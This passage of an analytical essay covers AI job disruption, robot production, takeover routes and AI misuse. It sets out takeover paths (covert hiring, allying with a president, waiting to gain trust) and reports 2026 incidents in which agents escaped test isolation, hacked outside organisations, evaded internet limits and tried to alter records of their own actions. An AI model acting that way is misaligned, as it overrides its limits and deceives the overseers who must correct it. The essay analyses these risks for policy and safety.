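Trade with China shows how a change can do lasting damage while barely affecting national figures. As Chinese exports grew, American factories that made furniture, clothing and toys closed or shrank. Daron Acemoglu and four co-authors (2016) estimated in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* that the United States lost 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs to this competition between 1999 and 2011. Those losses were spread over 12 years and amounted to less than 2% of all jobs.

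The losses were heavily concentrated in towns that depended on a few industries. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, 2021) compared local areas that faced different amounts of Chinese competition. That competition levelled off around 2010, yet in 2019 the more exposed places still had lower incomes and a smaller share of adults in work. Few people had moved away, and many who lost factory jobs stopped working.

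*Places versus People* (2025), a later paper by Autor and four co-authors, found that the number of jobs in these areas recovered after 2010. But the new jobs, often in shops, hospitals and schools, went mostly to young people and immigrants rather than to the former factory workers. A recovery in local employment therefore doesn't show that the people who lost their jobs recovered too.

AI may do less local damage than Chinese imports did, because much exposed office work is in large cities with many kinds of employer. In the China studies, places with specialised economies and few graduates suffered most. In the ADP data, employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, but by only 7% to 9% in the South and Midwest. A town that depends on a call centre or an insurer's claims office could still suffer as furniture towns did.

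New employers may also take time to appear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear before job creation, and uses American data since 1978 to separate existing firms from those that entered later. If much of the new work comes from firms that don't exist yet, people who need a job now could struggle for years even if the long-term outcome is good.

### Is slow disruption mild, or just less visible?

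Slow adoption reduces the harm. A worker who keeps her job until retirement is better off than one dismissed at 50 along with thousands of others with the same skills. School-leavers can also see that an occupation is shrinking and train for something else. But a 22-year-old who has just finished an accounting degree has fewer choices, and may be paying off a student loan for years.

Slow adoption makes job disruption milder but also less visible, because the remaining harm falls on people who are never hired. When a factory closes, the local newspaper reports it and the workers can claim unemployment benefits. People who have never had a job may not qualify for benefits and have no former colleagues to organise with. They are also among those with the least influence over employers.

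Some of the damage would be hard to reverse. In the attrition example, after ten years of slow decline, only about 10% of workers would have joined during that decade, compared with a third in a stable occupation. If employers then found they still needed experienced people, they could not train them quickly. Lambert and Schindler warn that a lasting fall in early-career hiring, whatever its cause, could have this effect.

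Job disruption is already plausible in a few occupations and will very probably spread as AI improves. Governments can repair much of the damage with income support, retraining and public hiring while they still have the money and political will, but they cannot give a person back ten years of a career. Job disruption is therefore a serious danger in its own right, even if it never leads to anything worse, such as the loss of bargaining power that gradual disempowerment requires.

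The political reaction has come before clear evidence of large job losses. Fortune (2026) reported a Quinnipiac poll in which 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities. In a Gallup survey of young Americans, the share enthusiastic about AI fell from 36% to 27% in a year. Students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, when he began talking about AI in May 2026, according to Isarta's *What If the Drop in Junior Employment Came Less from AI*. In his Seoul keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan warned that the backlash would grow if AI researchers simply accepted that AI would do much of their work.

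Others want governments to act before the evidence is conclusive. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined economists and AI researchers in a call to prepare for AI's economic effects, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Income support would help young people whether AI or remote work was keeping them out of jobs. But if remote work is the main cause, restricting AI would do little to help them. Firms might help more by bringing beginners and their managers into the office on the same days.

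## How fast can AI gain physical power, and does a takeover need it?

So far, AI has mainly changed the work people do on computers. To move goods, repair power lines or hold territory, an AI system needs machines it can direct or people who will act for it. The supply of suitable machines is small but growing quickly.

### Robots in 2026

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, and IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. China installed 354,000 in 2025, and the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, installed about 38,500, or about a ninth as many.

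A typical industrial robot is a programmable arm that welds or lifts parts in one place. An AI system that controlled thousands of these arms could stop production lines, but the arms couldn't leave the factory to repair a cable. Mobile robots are less common. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to IFR (2026).

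Humanoid robots could in principle use the tools, stairs and vehicles that people use. Research firms disagree about how many there are. Omdia counted roughly 13,000 deliveries in 2025, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a slightly higher figure, and CGTN (2026) reported an IDC estimate of about 18,000. For the first half of 2026, estimates range from 19,100 in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) to about 25,000 in Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)*. By the end of September, Counterpoint's count for the year had passed 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

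Few of these robots do factory work. IDC (2026) found that more than 85% were used for shows, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that 13% of shipments went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. That is about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while factories were on course to install more than 300,000 conventional robots. Smart Analytics Global put "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, but that category might include robots that greet visitors at theme parks. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of Chinese theme parks by the end of the year.

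There is some evidence that robots can do useful factory work. AgiBot says its robots can sort good products from faulty ones on a production line without a mistake. The first workstation took about four months to set up and later ones one to two weeks, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). These are the company's own figures for one narrow task. Toyota's ELEY, a wheeled robot with two-fingered arms, practised folding a T-shirt 1,500 times over two weeks before it could do so almost without error, according to Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak*. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says that humanoids meant to fill gaps in the workforce still need to reach human levels of dexterity and productivity.

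Some headlines make humanoid robots seem closer to mass use than they are. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that most of the 400,000 robots would be conventional machines and that Toyota has not yet approved a budget. Ekonomim, however, reported that Toyota would install 400,000 humanoids.

### From thousands to a billion

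One billion robots working day and night would put in as many hours as three billion people on eight-hour shifts, which is most of the world's workforce. There were roughly 20,000 modern humanoids at the start of 2026, so reaching a billion would take a 50,000-fold increase, or about 15.6 doublings.

| Starting stock | Doublings to reach one billion | Doubling every quarter | Doubling every year | Doubling every seven years |
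|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (humanoids in early 2026) | 15.6 | 4 years | 16 years | 109 years |
| 5 million (industrial robots in 2025) | 7.6 | 2 years | 8 years | 54 years |

The stock of industrial robots most recently doubled in a little under seven years. The starting number matters much less than the doubling time, since a company that began with 40,000 humanoids instead of 20,000 would be only one doubling ahead.

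Humanoid sales are more than doubling each year. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, about three times its figure for 2025. IDC forecasts 15 times as many, 750,000, for 2030, which implies roughly one doubling a year until then. If sales kept doubling every year after that, companies would have sold a billion humanoids by about 2040. That date is very uncertain, because IDC raised its 2030 forecast by half within months. Early growth is also a poor guide to later growth, because a company can double its output from 5,000 to 10,000 by renting another building, whereas going from 50 million to 100 million takes new mines, power stations and suppliers.

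### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, consider what would happen if robots could build more robots without human help. They expect this to begin after a software-driven intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. Once a company has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies at once, but it will need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. Data about physical work is also scarcer and more expensive to collect than data about office work. They call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

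Davidson and Hadshar expect the process to start with AI directing human workers. A builder might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so an AI system could watch her work, correct mistakes and reschedule the day's deliveries for the whole site. They think this could raise physical output about tenfold. Average workers would become twice as productive by working more like the best ones, better management would make firms three times as productive, and office workers who moved into manual jobs would double the manual workforce (2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round down).

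Tenfold seems too high for a quick gain. Some of the best firms do well because of their machines, location or products, which their rivals can't copy by taking advice. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for differences in equipment by assuming that AI would bring firms up to two standard deviations above the average, compared with three for individual workers. But building ten times as many houses would still take far more cement and timber. In Davidson's own growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold while machines and technology stay fixed. But even a modest gain would matter for power, because an AI system that told thousands of builders, drivers and electricians what to do would already be acting on the physical world for as long as they followed its instructions.

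Robots would then replace the workers. The mines, parts makers, chip plants and assembly lines would together have to reproduce all their own equipment, though no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast this could happen.

In 2022, American manufacturers' output was worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. By one estimate based on this ratio, they could double their buildings and equipment in about two years if they made nothing else. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less. However, the estimate leaves out mines, power stations and roads, which generally need more equipment for each dollar of output than factories do.

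The other estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years to allow for building new factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

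Robot prices have already fallen well below $100,000. Webtekno reports an IDC average of $29,600 for the first half of 2026, although this includes small, simple models. At that price, a robot as productive as Davidson and Hadshar assume would pay for itself in a month and a half. One that did a third of a single person's work would take 2.2 years, so robots' limited abilities are a bigger obstacle than their price.

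Growth could speed up as companies learn to make robots more cheaply. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, going from 20,000 robots to a billion would take just under six years, instead of sixteen at a constant growth rate. But the fifteenth doubling would add more than 300 million robots in about three weeks, which is hard to imagine with factories like today's.

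Davidson and Hadshar's last stage, nanotechnology, would use a different kind of factory. Small things are quicker to build than large ones, so engineers would have a reason to keep shrinking their machines. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and Davidson and Hadshar infer that machines could eventually double as quickly. The comparison makes such speeds physically conceivable, but flies and rats grow by eating food that already exists, and they don't need to manufacture computer chips. The case for AI-run robot factories does not depend on this stage.

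### What sets the doubling time

American aircraft production in the Second World War provides a rough check on the estimate of one doubling a year. Factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, or four doublings in four years. The government bought almost everything they could make, carmakers stopped producing cars for civilians, and millions of people changed jobs. Even so, Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, begun in 1941, did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944.

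This suggests that a complicated industry can double its output every year if a government makes it the highest priority. It is much weaker evidence that output could double fifteen times in a row, because a country can convert its existing car factories only once. In peacetime, according to Davidson and Hadshar, popular products such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. At that rate, humanoid robots would take 31 years to reach a billion.

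Bulk materials would probably not be the main limit. ELEY weighs about 50 kilograms, so a billion similar robots would weigh 50 million tonnes, and the world makes close to 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. Electricity would become a problem only at a late stage. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot could eventually run on 100 watts, about as much as a human body. At five times that, a million robots would draw half a gigawatt, less than one large power station supplies, and a billion would draw 500 gigawatts, roughly as much as the United States uses on average. The data centres directing the robots would need additional power.

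Chips and precision parts look harder to scale. Each robot needs chips to see and move, and the AI that directs it needs many more, so robot makers and AI companies would compete for output from the same chip plants. Chan and colleagues note that improvements in AI hardware typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. A few specialised suppliers make the equipment for the most advanced chip plants, and a shortage at one of them could delay everyone else.

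Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mining. This is a fair reading of history, but those economies grew by a few per cent a year. A mine that takes several years to open would be a much more serious delay for an economy that is supposed to double every year. Davidson and Hadshar accept that resources could be a bottleneck along the way and say the question needs more research.

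Permits are the limit that governments control most directly. Ordinary planning rules could add years to every factory and power line, and a government worried about AI could refuse permission altogether. One that feared a rival might waive the rules, as the US and Chinese governments do in *AI 2027*. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. China's lead in installing robots makes this more than a theoretical worry.

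One doubling a year therefore seems plausible for a determined government with very capable AI and robots that can do manual work. Nothing in the wartime figures comes close to a doubling every quarter for four years.

### Could people switch it off?

AI systems depend on many people. Technicians replace failed servers, engineers keep power stations running, and chip plants rely on staff and suppliers around the world. An AI system that killed these people, or lost their cooperation, would soon stop working. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI would destroy humanity within weeks of becoming superintelligent, unless it had first found another way to keep its hardware running.

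Escaping this dependence would take far fewer than a billion robots, but nobody knows how many it would take to run enough mines, power stations and chip plants. If a million were enough, getting there from 20,000 would take 5.6 doublings, which is less than six years at one doubling a year and about 17 months at one a quarter. If IDC is right, companies will have sold more than a million humanoids by the end of 2030, although machines like today's couldn't do the work.

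An off switch is also useful only if people realise they should use it, agree to do so and can cope without the system. Copies of an AI system might run in several countries, and each government might fear that shutting down its own copies would help its rivals. If hospitals, banks and electricity networks all relied on the system, a shutdown would hurt the country that ordered it. A shutdown would do less harm to a country that had adopted AI more slowly.

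A ruler can depend on the people they rule. Dictators have needed people to grow food, repair roads and run power stations, and some have stayed in power for decades. Robots would let an AI system do without people, but to take over, it would only have to ensure that enough people kept working for it.

### Control without robots

Luuk offers a simple way to think about what an AI system needs in order to affect the world. He scores its intelligence (I), its knowledge (K) and its control (C) from 0 to 1. Control means the actions it can actually carry out, given its permissions, tools and physical access. Its competence is then:

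IKC + KC + C

Every term contains C, so a brilliant system with no control can do nothing. In an invented example, a system with perfect intelligence and knowledge but a control score of only 0.05 would have a competence of 0.15. A mediocre system that scored 0.3 for intelligence, 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for control would have a competence of 1.32, almost nine times as much.

The formula is a sketch and nobody has measured these scores, but it explains why Luuk would rather restrict what AI systems can do than how intelligent they are. Control can change, however, and Luuk himself treats hacking and coercion as ways for a system to expand its permissions. People who fear a takeover expect a very intelligent system to be good at finding them.

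An AI system with access to a bank account could hire people online to rent computers, move equipment or sign contracts, and they might not know that their client was an AI. It could also try to persuade people to help for free. But helpers can change their minds and banks can freeze accounts, so such an arrangement could collapse as soon as somebody exposed it.

An alliance with a political leader would be sturdier. Suppose a president protected an AI system because it helped him against his opponents. The system would immediately benefit from his soldiers, buildings and legal authority, without waiting for robots to be built. To everyone else, this would look like a human seizure of power. The president might not discover that he had lost control until he ordered a change to the system and his officials, who by then took their instructions from it, did not carry it out.

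A system could also attempt a takeover entirely through computers. Luuk regards this as the main exception to his argument that physical experiments would slow a takeover, because trial and error is fast when everything is digital. An AI system that disabled payments or communications could do enormous harm. Keeping control afterwards would be harder, since people could disconnect networks and replace machines, and a system that couldn't act physically could stop them only by threatening something worse. Luuk recommends that designers "put physics in the loop" where the stakes are high, for example by requiring a person to turn a key before dangerous equipment will start.

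Finally, the system could wait. If it behaved well for years, people might build the robots, connect them and give it authority over them, as they do in *AI 2027*. Waiting is risky, though, because developers might discover the system's real goals or replace it with a successor that has different ones. A system that expected to be replaced within months might act early, while people could still stop it.

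Alliances and waiting seem the most likely of these routes to give AI lasting control, because they supply the physical help it lacks. Both also require people to keep granting AI authority. A shortage of robots makes a takeover without human help unlikely for some years, but it does little to prevent one that people unknowingly assist.

### AI agents that exceeded their permissions

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into computers without authorisation. In the largest, about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

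METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August.

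During training on 20 September, another OpenAI agent evaded restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By 9 September the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external hacking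 tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied similar behaviour in a simulation, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

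### Poor security or early loss of control?

All this can be seen as bad security management. Companies told capable systems to practise hacking, put them in environments with gaps and did not watch them closely enough. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and AISI had deliberately removed a safeguard that the public version has. On this reading, the remedies would be those Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as narrower permissions, better monitoring and automatic limits. METR's finding about motive fits this reading, because the OpenAI agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them rather than to gain control over people.

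Other details are harder to dismiss as poor security. A security gap explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them cooperated on an attack that nobody had ordered, or why they tried to alter their own records. A harmless-sounding aim was enough to lead them into a real company's systems. In AISI's tests, the newer model attacked outside targets more than four times as often as the older one. The problem may therefore grow as models improve, though a more capable model might just complete attacks that a weaker one would have tried and failed. OpenAI's September incident happened after the company had responded to the July attack.

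The two readings are compatible, and the evidence partly supports both. The agents did things their developers did not want, and weak security let them do so to real organisations. Stronger security would have prevented much of the harm without changing what the agents were inclined to do. How reassuring that is depends on whether security can keep improving as fast as the models do.

None of the incidents gave AI lasting power. The agents obtained access and information for a limited time, on human-owned computers, and the reported damage was to software and data. OpenAI contained them once it worked out what was happening. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their developers' computers and form networks that are hard to shut down. The nine days between the start of the July attack and OpenAI's discovery might have been long enough for such a system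 to copy itself elsewhere, but it would still have needed electricity, working chips and people to maintain both.

The incidents are also weak evidence about how a patient system would behave. Outsiders noticed these agents within days, whereas a system willing to wait would have had good reason to finish the test as instructed.

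## Does slow adoption also slow misuse?

Criminals can start using AI without retraining a workforce, passing a safety review or waiting for next year's budget. In their reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Slow economic change therefore wouldn't protect against misuse. For protection, they rely on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do, and on society becoming more resilient.

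Many defenders can't skip the slow steps in adopting new software. Before a hospital updates its software, it may have to check that its scanners will still work, wait for a supplier and find a time when a ward can manage without computers. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry malware exploited that flaw and disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals, many of which had not installed the fix.

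### Eight months of exposure

Suppose a closed AI model, one that people can use only through the developer's service, is good at breaking into hospital networks. Four months after it launches, an open-weight model can do the same. If a hospital starts work on its defenses the day the closed model launches and needs 12 months to finish, it is exposed to attacks using the open-weight model for eight months.

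| | Attackers have the capability | Hospital is protected | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 |
| Hospital works twice as fast | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 |
| Developers delay the open-weight model by three months | Month 7 | Month 12 | 5 |
| Hospital gets access three months before launch | Month 4 | Month 9 | 5 |
| All three | Month 7 | Month 3 | 0 |

Early access and delayed release save the same amount of time here, but a delay helps every hospital, while early access helps only those that receive it and have staff free to use it. The example also assumes that attackers wait for the open-weight model. If they can trick the closed model into helping them, the hospital could be exposed from the day the closed model launches.

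In practice, AI keeps improving while the hospital works. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models exceeded this trend. If open-weight models improved at that rate and the hospital always stayed eight months behind, attackers could complete tasks about three times as long as those it had prepared for (2^(8/4.7) ≈ 3.3). With a doubling time of eight months, AISI's November 2025 estimate, the tasks would be only twice as long. Faster AI progress therefore makes a slow hospital less safe even if the hospital gets no slower.

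### How far behind are open-weight models?

The four months in the example are at the short end of current estimates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models from 2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's data and found a similar gap for a later model. These estimates rest on few models and cover only hacking.

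The gap matters because developers of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developers permanently lose these options, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

Average scores can make a model that trails the best ones look safer than it is. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to CAISI (2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models, but no model had completed it even once before April.

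A 10% chance of breaking into a network may be enough for an attacker. One who tries ten similar networks at those odds has about a 65% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9^10). Narayanan argues that businesses will adopt AI agents slowly because the agents are unreliable, but a criminal who fails nine times can often move on to the next target. The real odds of success would be lower than in this test, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

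### What AI can do in tests, and what attackers have done

By December 2026, the best closed models could also break into a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

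The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave them more access than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was defending the network and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. AISI still considers the results a minimum estimate of what the models can do, partly because the models did original security research that it had not seen from earlier models.

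If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its measured gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April.

Attackers were using AI well before this. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few.

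In November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that connects to AI models and automates much of a cyberattack. The FBI said that criminals and states were using it, that people with little expertise could run complex attacks with it, and that some attackers had gained high-level access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). The tool's creator had withdrawn it in October, but copies are still circulating.

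Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They mostly ran it with cheap Chinese models from DeepSeek's Flash family, although it also works with Claude and GPT. This suggests that criminals don't need the most capable AI, so a longer delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones would do little to stop the attacks they already carry out.

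Recorded attacks are still poor evidence of how much harm AI adds. Some victims might have lost their data to human hackers anyway, and nobody counts the attacks that fail. It is also easy to blame AI for harm it didn't cause. A series of outages affected Microsoft 365, American flights and several banks within days of the FBI's warning, but Stanton (2026) notes in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence has linked them to ARTEX.

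### Finding a flaw is faster than fixing it

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, yet they mainly helped defenders, who can examine their own systems more closely than outsiders can. They don't claim such changes go smoothly. When internet attacks were new, 15-year-olds brought down leading online shops and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that AI will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk unless somebody invests in protecting them.

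The history of these tools is encouraging for large software companies, which can find a flaw, write a fix and send it to customers. A hospital must then install the fix, which is slower. If finding flaws and writing fixes took three of the hospital's 12 months, AI that did both instantly would cut its exposure from eight months to five. Chan and colleagues expect that cyber defence can keep pace with attack because both are largely digital, but this seems more likely for software than for the organisations that use it.

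Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to deal with weaknesses "within hours, not days" and to disconnect old systems they can't keep secure. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of the advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Organisations that have gone years without following this advice are unlikely to start dealing with weaknesses within hours just because the threat has grown.

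### Biological attacks

Biology is different because an attacker has to do physical work. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI helped 153 novices with laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, which was completing the core series of tasks. Four of the 77 people who could use AI and the internet completed it, compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet.

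This is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025, when the trial took place, did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The group with AI also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain this.

Later models may help more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI could outperform experts with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. If AI could watch a novice work and correct mistakes, as Davidson and Hadshar imagine for builders, it might also replace some of the skill that people now learn only by practice.

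An attacker using AI to develop a biological weapon would still need materials and specialised equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to focus on controlling these, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. Such checks would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. But if an attacker got past them, vaccines and treatments would take far longer to distribute than a software update, and a single attack could kill many people. Blocking AI help with biological weapons is therefore easier to justify than blocking help with hacking, even though there is weaker evidence that AI helps biological attackers.

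### Fraud

Fraud is probably the most common harmful use of AI, and it needs the least capable models. According to the FBI, Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, a third more than in 2023, and most of the losses came from fraud. The Federal Trade Commission received about as many fraud reports as the year before, but 38% of the people who filed them said they had lost money, up from 27%.

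Neither agency's figures separate fraud that used AI from other fraud, so they can't show how much AI contributed. They also leave out victims who never report their losses. But they do show how large the fraud business is, and AI could make it cheaper to run. A fraudster who once wrote to a hundred people can have a model write a personal message to each of a hundred thousand.

Developers can't easily stop scammers from using their models. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that each step of a scam can look innocent. A salesperson and a thief might both ask a model to read public profiles or write a friendly email to an accountant, and the model can't distinguish between them. Delaying the next open-weight model wouldn't help much either, because people have already downloaded models that write convincing letters. Banks can do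 more by holding unusual payments for a day and calling the customer.

### Restrict the models or strengthen the defences?

Thompson wants extraordinary government action even though the economy looks normal. He writes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets, whereas AI gains abilities its developers did not foresee. He argues that these unforeseen abilities justify rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

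In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan call government action more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They prefer resilience to nonproliferation (limiting who can build or obtain dangerous capabilities). They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive and worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, its methods are widely known, and rivals can catch up within months. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and keep tightening the rules as AI became cheaper to train, and one technical breakthrough could still defeat the whole system.

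The comparison with uranium is only partly convincing. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so governments can exert some control over who builds the models by controlling the chips. They lose that control when somebody publishes or steals a finished model, because copying it costs almost nothing. Restrictions could therefore delay the spread of a capability until then, but would be nearly useless afterwards.

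Thompson's point about unexpected abilities is a problem for both approaches. A hospital can't prepare for a specific attack that nobody has imagined, though backups and practice at working on paper would help against many kinds. A regulator that tests a model before its release might also miss the dangerous ability. When a test does find it, defenders get a warning, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan themselves see value in voluntary tests before release. The two sides come closest to agreeing on modest delays like these, and they disagree most about bans.

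### What a few months buy

A three-month delay would help some organisations more than others. If open-weight models are four months behind closed ones, the delay would extend that gap to seven months. A bank that needs two months to protect itself is safe even without the delay. A utility that needs six months would be exposed for two months without the delay, but fully protected with it. A hospital that needs 12 months would still be exposed for five months, down from eight.

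If capability kept doubling every 4.7 months, delaying every open-weight model by three months would leave attackers able to complete tasks about twice as long as the hospital was ready for, instead of more than three times as long. This would help, but researchers and businesses would also have to wait for every model, and the hospital would not be fully protected unless it also became faster.

Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore right that delay is no substitute for resilience, but delay still matters while hospitals need a year to strengthen their defences. A few months' delay helps most when defenders use the time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing tries to do this by giving selected organisations early access to a powerful model to find flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan call it important but insufficient, since most schools and small hospitals have nobody who could do this work.

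### Have governments paid for resilience?

Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming". Strengthening thousands of hospitals and power companies requires laws, money and cooperation between agencies. Restrictions are easier to defend politically because they mainly burden a few AI companies.

The available evidence mostly supports this criticism. In 2025, the main American agency for protecting civilian networks lost about a third of its staff, and the health department began winding down almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, which can be produced unusually quickly. In December 2026, the FBI launched a campaign to help organisations defend themselves against attackers who use AI (Otto, 2026, *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*). The campaign will last 90 days, a quarter of the time the hospital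 in the example needs.

Britain has done more. In January 2026 it announced over £210 million for a plan to make public services more secure, and DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes tests of leading AI models for defending government networks. Even so, Engadget reported that some online services of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, were down for days around the start of December after a hack that used AI. One attack doesn't show that the plan has failed, since replacing old systems takes years, but attackers exploit that delay.

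So the investment in resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan prefer is mainly a proposal. They warn that without it, governments may end up imposing restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. Judging by the record so far, that outcome seems quite likely.

### Whose adoption matters

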